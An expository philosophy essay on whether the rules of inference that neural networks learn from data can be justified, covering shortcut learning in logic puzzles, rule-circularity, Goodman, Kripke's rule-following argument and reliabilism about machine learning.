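# Justifying the Rules of Inference That AI Systems Learn from Data

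## What a learned rule of inference is and what justifying it would require

A rule of inference is a general way of passing from premises to a conclusion. The most familiar one is modus ponens, which lets us infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q". Logicians call a rule valid if it can never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A reader can check that modus ponens is valid by going through the four ways for p and q to be true or false. Only one of them makes both premises true, and in that one q is true as well. Affirming the consequent, which would let us infer "p" from "q" and "if p then q", fails the same check because its premises are true and its conclusion is false when q is true and p is false.

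Neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, also draw conclusions from premises, but they learn how to do this by fitting data instead of being given rules. A learned inference pattern is a regular way of getting from inputs to conclusions that a network acquires through this fitting. The pattern may match a rule that a logician would accept, either on all inputs or only on most. Justifying the pattern would require showing that it leads to true conclusions often enough and that the system or its user is entitled to rely on it.

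### Written rules and trained weights

A theorem prover is a program that derives conclusions by applying a fixed list of rules. Programmers write the rules, and a logician can prove each one valid before anyone runs the program. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1977 computer proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, was similarly transparent. Their machine spent over a month checking 1,834 basic maps, too much work for a person to retrace. But Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that Appel and Haken could in principle say what the machine was doing at any moment, such as looking for a four-colouring of map 734 as a person would.

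A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps and contains no such list. The input enters as numbers, and at each step the network multiplies the incoming numbers by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on in slightly altered form. The weights determine the output. They start out random, so the first outputs are useless. During training, a program feeds in an example with a known answer and measures how far the output is from that answer. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have brought the output closer, and moves the weight that way. After many examples, the outputs mostly match the known answers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also get their weights this way, first by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection and then through further rounds that reward some outputs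 over others.

To check whether the fit extends beyond the examples they used, developers hold some examples back as a test set. The share of these that the network gets right is its test accuracy. The training and test examples usually come from the same source and so have the same data distribution (the probabilities with which different inputs occur). High test accuracy is then good evidence about more inputs of the same kind, but the inputs in real use are often different. Training commonly assumes that all examples are independent draws from a single distribution, and *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) describes that assumption as very hard to meet in a real-world setting.

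The training procedure is understood, and students in a first course on machine learning often have to program it, as Duede and Davey note. But the finished network is opaque. Anyone who has the file can read every weight in it and still not know what rule takes the inputs to the outputs.

### One puzzle and two ways to answer it

Suppose developers train a network on puzzles such as "Alice is kind. If kind, happy. Is Alice happy?" The form comes from SimpleLogic, a family of artificial puzzles that Zhang, Li and colleagues used to test an early language model in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). Each puzzle gives some facts, some conditionals and a question. The correct answer is "yes" if the facts and conditionals together prove the property in question, and "no" otherwise. "No" therefore means "not provable" and leaves open whether Alice is happy.

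One way to answer is to chain the conditionals. This method starts with a list of the stated facts, adds the then-part of every conditional whose if-part is already on the list, and repeats until there is nothing new to add. Each addition is a step of modus ponens. The answer is "yes" if the property is on the final list and "no" otherwise. Consider a longer puzzle, "Alice is kind. If kind, happy. If happy, calm. If calm and brave, famous. Is Alice famous?" The list grows from kind to happy to calm and stops there, because nothing proves that Alice is brave, so the answer is "no".

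The other way is to count the conditionals, answering "yes" if there are many and "no" if there are few. This gives the wrong answer on the puzzle about kind Alice but does rather well over a large collection. An extra conditional can make new properties provable but can never make a provable property unprovable, so "yes" tends to become more common as the number of conditionals grows, even in carefully constructed data. In one of Zhang and colleagues' collections, 92.7% of the puzzles with eighty conditionals had the answer "yes". Researchers call the count a statistical shortcut, a feature of the input that correlates with the right answer in the data but plays no part in the correct rule.

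A hypothetical example shows how hard it can be to tell counting from chaining. In half the test puzzles there are many conditionals, and "yes" is correct for 90% of them. In the other half there are few, and "no" is correct for 90%. Counting scores 90% and chaining scores 100%, a gap a developer would notice. But training can also produce a network that chains correctly for three rounds and falls back on counting when a puzzle needs more. If 95% of the test puzzles need three rounds or fewer, and counting gets 90% of the rest right, the network scores 99.5%. A developer might attribute the missing 0.5% to noise. Yet the same network would score only about 50% on a test where every puzzle needs six rounds and "yes" and "no" are equally common whatever the number of conditionals.

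### Four questions

Asking whether a learned pattern is justified runs together at least four questions:

1. Which pattern does the system use?
2. Is that pattern valid, or at least reliable, and over what range of inputs?
3. Is the system justified in using it?
4. Is a person justified in relying on the system?

Confusing these questions hardly matters with a theorem prover, because reading the program goes a long way towards answering all of them. With a trained network, answering one question doesn't answer the others.

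Correct answers are weaker evidence than they seem of which pattern a network has learned. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) discusses an account of inference by the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, which distinguishes having a rule as part of one's make-up from behaving in line with it. A system can behave in line with a rule it does not have, and it can also have a rule but often break it through errors in carrying it out. For example, a network that chains conditionals but sometimes loses track of one in long puzzles could score lower than a network that only counts.

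*Exactness at Inference* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, that no language model has learned any rule of logic. It starts with a network that has seen that Paris is in France and France is in Europe. According to the paper, the network can place Paris in Europe only because training stored the three names at suitable distances from one another, and nothing in it represents the general rule that if a is in b and b is in c, then a is in c. The network therefore fails on Kyoto, Japan and Asia if it has no stored position for Kyoto. The paper extends this account to language models in general, arguing that a correct syllogism is a highly probable string of words and that performance drops sharply when researchers replace familiar nouns with invented ones. This drop is good evidence that the models that showed it relied on something besides the rule, but it doesn't seem nearly enough to establish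 the claim about all language models.

People who build logic puzzles for current models evidently still take the worry seriously. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses fresh random strings for the properties and reshuffles the names for every puzzle, so that no word can hint at the answer. It creates unprovable puzzles by corrupting one randomly chosen premise in a working proof, because always corrupting a premise in the same place would reveal which puzzles were unprovable. Such precautions deal with the shortcuts that the designers thought of, but they may leave others.

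**Validity and reliability.** Knowing which pattern a network follows doesn't settle whether the pattern is a good one. Gottlieb and colleagues give the example of affirming the consequent, which is formal and general and therefore a rule, but a bad one. A pattern that isn't valid may still be reliable, meaning that it yields true conclusions at a high rate over a stated range of inputs. If *f(x)* is the network's answer to puzzle *x* and *y* is the correct answer, the error rate under a distribution *D* is the probability that *f(x)* differs from *y* when *x* is drawn from *D*. Changing *D* can change the error rate even if the network stays the same. The half-chaining network above has an error rate of 0.5% under one distribution and 50% under another, so describing it as "99.5% reliable" is incomplete without naming the distribution. Chaining has an error rate of zero under every distribution.

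**The system's own justification.** Some philosophers would reject the question of whether the system itself has a justification, because justification applies to inferences and it is controversial whether language models make any. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if these models think at all, they think by association, as when "salt" brings "pepper" to mind. A person who makes that association has not reasoned well or badly. If language models only associate, they make no inferences that could be justified. Gottlieb and colleagues also warn against concluding that a system makes inferences just because it has an ability that seems to require them. A person's early visual system has to infer distances and shapes from ambiguous signals, but nobody concludes that the person performed an inference.

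Philosophers disagree about what an inference is. Paul Boghossian holds that a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, which is a demanding condition for a network to meet. Cameron Buckner's condition is much weaker. He treats inference as a refined sort of association, a judgement that the present case resembles earlier ones. A lioness makes such a judgement when she has learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack, and a trained network could plausibly make one too. Process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, is less demanding in another way, because the believer need not be able to show that the process is reliable.

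We can ask whether a person is justified in relying on a network without settling whether the network thinks. Duede and Davey imagine a mathematician who trains a network to tell whether a graph is four-colourable. It has never made a mistake on graphs outside its training set. She runs it on Appel and Haken's 1,834 cases, and after a minute it classifies them all as four-colourable. Duede and Davey argue that she now has strong inductive grounds for believing the four colour theorem, like the grounds one has for trusting a mathematical genius with a superb record whose explanations nobody can follow. They deny that this amounts to mathematical knowledge, because she cannot say what reasoning, if any, the network did.

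Not everyone would draw the line there. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that even Appel and Haken's result rested on the empirical premise that carefully written programs reliably output truths. If he was right, the written program and the trained network differ in how much evidence supports them but hardly in the kind of evidence. Duede and Davey side instead with Tyler Burge, who compared the computer to a mathematician's memory. On his view, one may rely on it without first running experiments on it, as long as there is no sign that it has gone wrong. Burge's comparison applies only to a machine whose steps people understand, so it does not extend to a trained network. *Grounds for trust* (2019) addresses the related problem of how to justify computer simulations whose steps nobody can survey.

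Whether a person is justified in trusting a pattern is also a separate question from whether the pattern is valid. Someone who has watched the counting network succeed for months on puzzles from one source has a fair reason to expect its next answer to be right, even though the pattern is invalid and she may be wrong about what it is. Someone who has seen only ten answers from a network that chains perfectly has very little reason to trust it.

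### Two standards for a good pattern

The standard for deductive patterns such as chaining is truth preservation, which means that true premises must never lead to a false conclusion. A single counterexample shows that a pattern fails this standard, however rare such cases are in practice.

Most of the inferences people want from AI systems are not deductive. A forecast of rain or a diagnosis from a scan goes beyond its premises, and a good method will sometimes lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Requiring truth preservation would rule out every such method, so these methods need other tests. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, the conclusions match what happens. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Coherence means that the probabilities fit together, so that "rain"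 and "no rain" add up to 100% and "rain and wind" is never given a higher probability than "rain". A forecaster can pass some of these tests and still be of little use. One who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is coherent and, over the years, well calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

The counting pattern is a fallacy as a deduction, but it can be reasonable as a forecast. If a puzzle with eighty conditionals is drawn from the collection in which 92.7% of such puzzles have the answer "yes", a reported probability of about 93% is very well calibrated. It stays calibrated only while the puzzles come from that collection. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the system's output is meant as a proof or an estimate before using test results to judge it.

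*On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) objects to treating predictive success as reasoning of either sort, because a network approximates a function and interpolation is not inference. This objection concerns which pattern the network uses and whether "inference" is the right word for it. It doesn't affect the accuracy of the forecasts, which may be all that someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know.

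### Conclusions that people cannot check

Justifying learned rules matters in practice largely because users can't easily check every output. Checking can quickly fail even in mathematics, where it is supposed to be possible. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It also reports that OpenAI concedes that some of the other results may be faulty. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of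 Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Experts cannot always check a proof by reading it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that human attention is finite and that a flood of machine-made proofs will exhaust it, so posting a result is different from having the community vet it. They are not neutral, since they have argued against formal program verification since 1979, and part of their complaint is about understanding, which a Lean check does not provide. Still, if a proof has no Lean version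 and experts cannot follow it, accepting it means trusting whatever produced it.

A track record could support that trust if outsiders could see all of it. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. How much that list would reveal about the model's reliability depends on how often the model produced no proof and how often it produced a wrong one that somebody then filtered out, since only a wrong proof makes a false claim.

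Several kinds of evidence could help justify trust in a learned pattern. Philosophical argument comes first, because it is unclear how anyone justifies even modus ponens without using it, and because philosophers disagree about whether a reliable process is enough for justification. Statistical theory gives conditions under which a low error rate on a sample carries over to new cases. In controlled experiments, researchers change the data in logic puzzles or in problems about physical laws and probabilities, and record whether the answers remain correct. Language models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these reasoning traces seem to show the rule directly, provided that they report the computation the model performed. Other researchers look for the components of the network that carry out a behaviour, though a different explanation might fit just as well. For some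 networks, formal proof can establish how the network behaves on every input in a stated range. The remaining option is to leave the pattern unexamined and check each conclusion separately, as Lean does with a proof.

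## Philosophical arguments about how any basic rule can be justified

Boghossian (2001) points out in *Knowledge of Logic* that justifying modus ponens with a truth table already takes a step of modus ponens. The table goes through the four ways for p and q to be true or false, and establishes that if p and "if p then q" are both true, then q is true. We then suppose that both are true and conclude that q is true. Someone who didn't already accept modus ponens would have no reason to draw that conclusion.

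Logicians who build a system from axioms run into the same difficulty. They can derive new rules from old ones, but they need at least one rule to start with. In many systems that rule is modus ponens, which they assume rather than derive. If modus ponens is justified, something other than a derivation justifies it. The same thing might justify some of the patterns a neural network learns from data, even though they aren't derived from axioms as many of a theorem prover's rules are.

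Philosophers trying to justify basic rules have mostly had people in mind. They do not apply their accounts to trained networks, so any implications for networks have to be inferred.

### The Tortoise and Achilles

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue in the journal *Mind*, in which Achilles tries to get a Tortoise to accept the conclusion of a simple argument:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
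- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept that Z must be true if they are. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, "If A and B are true, Z must be true," and the Tortoise agrees. Achilles thinks that the Tortoise now has to accept Z. The Tortoise replies that this is another hypothetical, D, "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true," and that he might accept A, B and C without seeing that D is true. He is willing to grant D as well, but then he wants E, which adds D to the list of conditions, and so on, so he never has to accept Z.

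Carroll doesn't explain what went wrong. On a common reading, the mistake was to add the rule as a premise, C. A premise is something to believe, while a rule of inference is a way of getting from beliefs to a further belief. Once Achilles had added C, the Tortoise needed another rule to get from the longer list of premises to Z.

Boghossian uses a similar regress in his half of Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning*. In his example, he believes that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall today. He sees on the calendar that it is the 20th and concludes, by modus ponens, that she is playing. Many philosophers would say that this inference justifies his conclusion only if he can tell, by reflection, that his premises support it. Suppose he knows that every inference by modus ponens is valid. To apply this knowledge, he has to reason that his inference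 is by modus ponens and is therefore valid. This reasoning also uses modus ponens, so on this view he could justifiably make the first inference only if he could already justifiably make another of the same kind.

Crispin Wright suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the problem might be avoided if seeing that the inference is valid justifies the conclusion directly, as seeing the sky justifies the belief that it is blue. Boghossian finds this hard to believe. Someone who looks at dark clouds and expects rain has made an inference, even if it was too quick to notice, because the clouds and the rain are different things. He thinks that going from "if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true" to "I am justified in believing the conclusion" takes an inference for the same reason.

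If the regress argument is right, every reasoner must be able to make some inferences without relying on a stated rule, so a network cannot be faulted just because its patterns exist only as dispositions in its weights. Even a theorem prover does nothing with a written rule until a computer executes the code. Similarly, a user who types modus ponens into a chatbot's prompt adds one more sentence, which the model can act on only through patterns it already has. The regress argument does not show which unwritten patterns are good.

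### Defending a rule by using it

If every argument for modus ponens has to use modus ponens, one option is to accept such arguments anyway. They are called rule-circular because each one uses a rule in one of its steps to argue that the same rule is sound. Boghossian contrasts them with arguments that list their conclusion among their premises, which assume what they are supposed to establish and can "prove" anything. The truth-table argument for modus ponens doesn't have its conclusion as a premise. It could also have failed, since there might have been no true premises from which one step of modus ponens leads to the conclusion that the rule is valid.

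The argument still can't persuade anyone who doubts modus ponens, because the doubter will reject the step that uses it. Michael Dummett thought that this matters only if the aim is to persuade, and that a philosopher who already accepts the rule can reasonably use it to understand why it is valid. Boghossian says he does not understand what explaining a logical law would amount to, but he agrees that failing to persuade the doubter doesn't defeat the argument. He thinks some reasons justify a belief even though they can't persuade a determined sceptic, and that our reasons for believing that other people have minds are probably of this kind.

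He also argues that if rule-circular arguments are worthless, nothing justifies basic logic. Even W. V. O. Quine's proposal to justify logic by experience relies on such arguments. Quine wanted to choose the combination of scientific theory and logic that best predicts what we observe. But comparing the combinations takes reasoning such as "the best set of predictions is the one with property F; this set has F; so this set is best," which uses the basic rules it is supposed to support. The sceptic's conclusion would be unjustified too, because the sceptic reached it by deduction.

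A more serious problem is that bad rules can pass the same test. In 1960 Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules:

- From p, infer "p tonk q".
- From "p tonk q", infer q.

Together, the two tonk rules lead from any statement to any other. "Snow is white" gives "snow is white tonk the moon is made of cheese", which gives "the moon is made of cheese". Yet someone who reasons with tonk can defend the first rule much as we defend modus ponens. She starts with a principle about the word's meaning, that "p tonk q" is true exactly when "p" is true tonk "q" is true. She then supposes that p, so "p" is true. The first tonk rule lets her infer that "p" is true tonk "q" is true. By her principle, "p tonk q" is then true, so she concludes that if p, then p tonk q. Wright devised this argument, and a similar one defends the second rule.

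An even simpler case is the rule "from any statement, infer that all snow is white." If we assume any statement P, the rule lets us infer that all snow is white. So if P, then all snow is white, whatever P is, and the rule appears to be valid.

Boghossian replies that a rule-circular argument justifies a rule only if the rule helps to give some word its meaning. He thinks "if" gets its meaning from certain inferences that people are disposed to make with it, including modus ponens. The snow rule doesn't help to give "all" or "snow" its meaning. The tonk rules fail because they don't give "tonk" a meaning. When p is true and q is false, the first rule requires "p tonk q" to be true and the second requires it to be false, so no truth table fits. His condition excludes the bad rules, but Boghossian concedes that nobody has a definitive account of which inferences fix a word's meaning.

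The tonk case suggests that a network's endorsement of its own reasoning is weak evidence that the reasoning is reliable. Suppose we give the network that counts conditionals a puzzle containing eighty of them and ask whether counting is a reliable method. It will answer "yes" because there are eighty conditionals. A language model that assesses its own arguments may well do better, but it still relies on patterns that might be at fault. A failed self-check would be more informative. If a pattern leads to the conclusion that it is unreliable, either the conclusion is true or the pattern has produced a false conclusion.

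### Hume's problem and Goodman's answer

David Hume raised the parallel problem for induction in 1739. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has. Logic alone doesn't guarantee that it will, since we can suppose it won't without contradiction. Expecting the future to resemble the past has worked well so far, but to conclude that it will keep working, we have to assume that the future will resemble the past.

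The same kind of circular argument can support a bad rule. Someone who always expects the opposite of what has happened before will be wrong most of the time. If we point out her record, she can reply that, by her own rule, past failures are a reason to expect success.

Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, find the same structure in other basic ways of forming beliefs. One is inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Any argument that this method is reliable seems to need the method itself or something like it. Similarly, we can't check our memory against the facts without remembering the earlier checks.

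Hume's problem arises for every conclusion that developers draw from a test set, because they infer from the network's past answers how it will do on new inputs. It also arises for other kinds of models, such as a weather model built from physical equations, because the evidence for those equations is past observations.

In the 1950s Nelson Goodman proposed to stop looking for a foundation. He argued that we justify an inference by showing that it follows our rules, and justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this was circular but thought the circularity harmless. He held that we justify deductive and inductive rules in the same way. John Rawls later called the end point of such adjustments reflective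 equilibrium.

Goodman also showed that "expect observed regularities to continue" is not yet a usable rule. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future time *t* and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we expect the first regularity to continue, we predict green emeralds after *t*, and if we expect the second to continue, we predict blue ones. Goodman preferred "green" because people have a long history of making predictions with it. Training data leave a similar choice open. If every training puzzle needs at most three rounds of chaining, the examples fit both full chaining and the pattern that chains for three rounds and then counts. A network has no history of past predictions to guide it, so which pattern it acquires depends on its design and training procedure.

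Gilbert Harman adopts a general form of reflective equilibrium, in which we may keep our present beliefs and methods until they conflict, and should then make whatever small changes restore coherence. Boghossian objects that "coherence" means little until we know what follows from what, so we need justified logical rules before we can tell whether our beliefs cohere. This objection seems right if reflective equilibrium is supposed to explain why logic is justified, but it has less force against Goodman's procedure as a way of correcting some rules while relying on others.

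Training a network resembles half of Goodman's procedure, because it adjusts the network's pattern to fit answers that people accept. The other half is rejecting an accepted answer because it conflicts with a good rule. A developer can use modus ponens to reject a wrong label on a logic puzzle because she can state the rule. Nobody can use a network's learned pattern this way until someone has worked out what it is, so on Goodman's account a learned pattern that nobody can state would have only partial support.

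### Blind but blameless reasoning

Boghossian argues that a person can be unjustified in using a rule even if the rule never fails. Fermat's last theorem states that if x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2, then xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ. Someone who has never heard of the theorem or Andrew Wiles's proof might still immediately conclude, whenever she meets four such numbers, that xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. She would always be right, but it would be absurd to call her conclusions justified. This is a problem for at least the simplest form of process reliabilism.

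If reliability is not enough, and if the concert example rules out requiring people to know that their inferences are good, the right requirement must be somewhere in between. Boghossian calls reasoning that meets it blind but blameless. The reasoner is entitled to make the inference even though she has no justification to offer for it. He explains this entitlement by saying that some inferences are part of having a concept. To have the concept "if", he thinks, a person must be disposed to infer q from p and "if p then q". Nobody can reasonably ask her to justify this rule, modus ponens, before she uses it, because without the disposition she would have no thoughts involving "if".

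Tonk seems to be a counterexample, since following its rules is supposed to be part of having the concept "tonk", and nobody is entitled to infer everything from anything. Boghossian replies that nobody can have such a concept. A person who followed the tonk rules would have to be ready to infer any statement from any other, and we could no longer recognise her as believing or inferring anything.

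That reply doesn't work for "boche", a French term of abuse for Germans that Dummett used as an example. To have this concept, a person must be willing to infer that someone who is German is boche, and that someone who is boche is cruel. People plainly did think this way, and they were not entitled to. Boghossian calls such concepts defective because having them rules out asking whether anything fits them. The concept of a neutrino allows that question. A physicist who has it accepts only that if there are particles of the kind the theory describes, they are neutrinos, so she can have the concept and deny that neutrinos exist. Boghossian thinks we should always use the conditional version of a concept when there is one. There can't be one for "if", because we would need "if" to state it. We therefore have no choice but to use "if" unconditionally, and we can't be blamed for doing so.

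Schechter and Enoch make three objections. First, concepts contribute little to this explanation. The reasoner is excused because she could not have done otherwise, and that principle has nothing specially to do with concepts. Second, they want an account that covers all basic methods, but a small child can be justified in relying on her memory without having the concept of the past, and a person can have the concept of an explanation without being disposed to believe the best one. Third, blamelessness could show at most that we may use modus ponens. Sometimes we are required to use it, and it would be odd if the permission and the requirement had entirely different sources.

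The objection about coverage matters most for AI, where few of the useful patterns are deductive. On Boghossian's account, a network that chains conditionals might be entitled to use modus ponens, if networks can have concepts at all. Training would then have given it the concept and the entitlement together. The counting network would have no such entitlement, since it has no disposition to use modus ponens. Intermediate cases are hard to judge, because competent users of "if" can also depart from the rule. The logician Vann McGee, for example, has surely mastered the concept, yet he denies that modus ponens holds in every case.

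This account would not justify the inferences of a network that predicts disease from scans, because no familiar concept requires anyone to infer that diagnosis from those pixels. Inventing a concept that required the inference would not justify it either. Suppose a network labels some defendants "high-risk" on the basis of their records, and a court infers from the label that they will offend again. If we define "high-risk" by these two steps, it has the same structure as "boche", and having the word would not entitle anyone to make the prediction.

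### Why modus ponens and not Fermat's theorem

Schechter, in *Small Steps and Great Leaps in Thought*, develops the Fermat example into a general test. He imagines aliens who can prove Fermat's Last Theorem in four lines. They use all our rules and one more, which takes them straight from "x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2" to "xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ", without any rapid calculation in between. This rule is as basic for them as modus ponens is for us, and it never leads from truth to falsehood. Schechter asks why we are justified in using modus ponens when they are not justified in using their rule.

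Most of the obvious answers apply equally to modus ponens and the Fermat rule. Both are perfectly reliable. The aliens could find their rule as obvious and as impossible to give up as we find modus ponens, and they might even have evolved to use it. Modus ponens may seem harmless because it adds nothing that wasn't already implicit in the premises, but this is also true of the Fermat rule. It reaches the same conclusion as a long series of harmless steps, so it can't lead to a false conclusion if those steps can't.

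Schechter and Enoch's answer starts from projects that every rational person has to engage in, such as explaining the world and deciding what to do. They argue that we are justified in using a basic method if we need it to succeed in one of these projects. This would justify inference to the best explanation and memory as well as modus ponens. It could also explain why we are sometimes required to use a rule, because the projects are not optional. The Fermat rule fails the test because the aliens could do without it and prove the theorem by a longer route.

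Schechter adds some restrictions to deal with awkward cases:

- A tobacco company might fund a scientist's research only if she infers that every tobacco product is harmless. The rule would then help her to explain the world, but only by bringing in money. To count, a rule has to help because reasoning with it does some of the work.
- Another rule draws the same conclusions as modus ponens and adds each time that the Fermat rule never fails. It is at least as useful as modus ponens but assumes more than the job requires.
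- A third is modus ponens with an exception for conclusions about narwhals. It is nearly as useful and assumes less, but the exception is arbitrary.

Schechter admits that his case rests on elimination. He thinks the problems for the other views are devastating and those for his own are merely serious. He has no explanation of what makes a project rationally required, and suggests that it may be a brute fact. Another worry is that needing a method doesn't make it likely to lead to the truth. Schechter and Enoch think they can answer this, but it seems to be the main reason to hesitate about their view.

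A trained network can closely resemble the aliens. Schechter considers a rule for inferring a scientific theory from a large body of experimental data in a single step. He denies that we could be justified in using it as a basic rule, even if it led to the same theory as careful reflection would. The network that chains for three rounds and then counts resembles the narwhal case, because it stops using modus ponens at an arbitrary point.

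The comparison has limits. The aliens do no hidden calculation, while a network does a great deal of arithmetic between input and output. Some of this arithmetic might amount to a series of small, acceptable steps, but we would have to examine the network's interior to find out. More importantly, Schechter objects only to using the Fermat rule as basic. Aliens who had a proof that the rule is valid would be justified in using it. Similarly, a user who trusts a network because of its test results relies on induction from those tests and doesn't make the network's inference herself, so she may be justified even if the network is not.

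### Kripke's "quus"

Asking whether a person is justified in following a rule assumes that there is a fact about which rule she follows. Saul Kripke challenged this in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

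- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. Kripke agreed that the suggestion that she meant quus is crazy, but thought that if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic lets her consult every fact about her mind and past behaviour. She can't answer the sceptic by saying that she learned a general instruction for adding, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way.

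A more promising reply is that she was disposed to answer 125 all along, meaning she would have given that answer if anyone had asked. Kripke had two objections. One is that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those. It doesn't help to appeal to what she would answer with a bigger brain and a longer life, because nobody knows what that would be unless we assume that she would go on adding. The other objection is that her dispositions include errors. If she regularly forgets to carry, her dispositions match a function that isn't addition, and her mistakes would count as correct answers. We could set the errors aside only if we already knew which function she meant.

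Kripke argued that having something like an adding machine in her head would not settle the matter either. A physical machine is finite too, and its gears can slip. Its physical makeup doesn't determine whether a given output counts as a malfunction, because that depends on what the designer wanted the machine to compute.

Kripke found it intolerable to conclude that nobody ever means anything. On Wittgenstein's behalf, he proposed giving up the facts that the sceptic demands while keeping our ordinary talk of meaning. The dispute is still open. Other philosophers defend more elaborate versions of the appeal to dispositions, or hold that it is a basic fact that someone means addition by "plus", which needs no further explanation.

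Developers of a neural network have something close to what the sceptic offers, because they can read every weight and compute the network's answer to any puzzle it accepts. For the network that chains for three rounds and then counts, they can find out exactly what it will answer when a puzzle needs six rounds. They can say that it follows the chaining rule and makes mistakes on long puzzles, or that it follows a rule of chaining three times and then counting, and makes no mistakes. Both descriptions fit the same weights and answers. If Kripke is right, an answer counts as a mistake only by a standard from outside the network, such as a specification, which states precisely what a correct output is.

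Kripke's argument therefore casts much more doubt on the claim that a network has learned modus ponens than on the claim that its answers are reliable. A developer can count how many answers match the specification without deciding which rule the network follows. But because a network can accept only inputs up to some maximum length, even a complete list of its answers would fit countless rules that differ on longer puzzles, just as the woman's past sums fit both plus and quus.

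## Reliability as a justification for trusting machine learning

According to process reliabilism, whether a network's answers are justified depends mainly on how often it is right, whatever rule it uses. Alvin Goldman proposed the theory in a 1979 paper, "What Is Justified Belief?". He noticed that the methods of forming beliefs we disapprove of, such as guessing and wishful thinking, often produce false beliefs, while those we approve of, such as careful reasoning and seeing something clearly, mostly produce true ones. He concluded that a belief is justified if the method that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the method works.

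A reliability standard for inference has to take the premises into account, because even a valid rule can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Goldman called an inferential process conditionally reliable if its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are true. A conclusion is justified if a conditionally reliable process led to it from justified premises. Modus ponens is conditionally reliable because its conclusion is always true when its premises are. A network's pattern for inferring a disease from a scan can also be conditionally reliable, even though true premises don't guarantee its conclusion.

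Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, think that people who use machine learning are mostly reliabilists without realising it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman, in which a novice and an expert bird-watcher both correctly believe that they are looking at a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, but the expert is justified, even though she couldn't describe the processes in her brain that led her to recognise the bird. A well-trained image classifier is opaque in much the same way. Smart and colleagues also mention dragonflies, which find water by the polarised light it reflects. This method is reliable only where there is no oil, because oil polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies land in it and get stuck.

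### Durán's indicators of reliability

Goldman's theory doesn't tell a scientist how to find out whether a particular algorithm is reliable. Durán (2025) tries to explain how in *Beyond transparency*, using computational reliabilism, which he and Nico Formanek first developed for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true outputs most of the time. This tendency includes cases that haven't come up yet. Durán's earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, instead defined reliability by how often the outputs are right.

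The evidence for reliability comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators. They are external to the algorithm, so nobody has to trace how it reached a given output. He sorts them into three groups:

- **Technical performance:** error rates, tests on unfamiliar data, and the past success of the methods that the developers used.
- **Scientific practice:** the expert judgement and established science that the developers built into the algorithm.
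- **Social assessment:** other researchers' attempts to test, replicate and criticise the results.

Durán applies these to a system from BenevolentAI, which a team led by Peter Richardson used to look for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19. The system links diseases, genes and drugs in a large graph. It picked out baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. The graph shows that baricitinib blocks a protein that helps the virus enter cells, as well as proteins that carry signals in the immune system. Someone who thinks justification requires transparency would point to these links.

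Durán looks at the indicators instead. On the technical side, the system explores the graph with best-first search, which follows the most promising link first and had worked well in similar projects. A bad history would count against a system, as it does for Durán's example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses because nobody had tested its software thoroughly. On the scientific side, the developers built the graph from accepted genetics and pharmacology. Durán imagines another version that finds the same drug by data analysis alone, and argues that researchers could not take its suggestion at face value.

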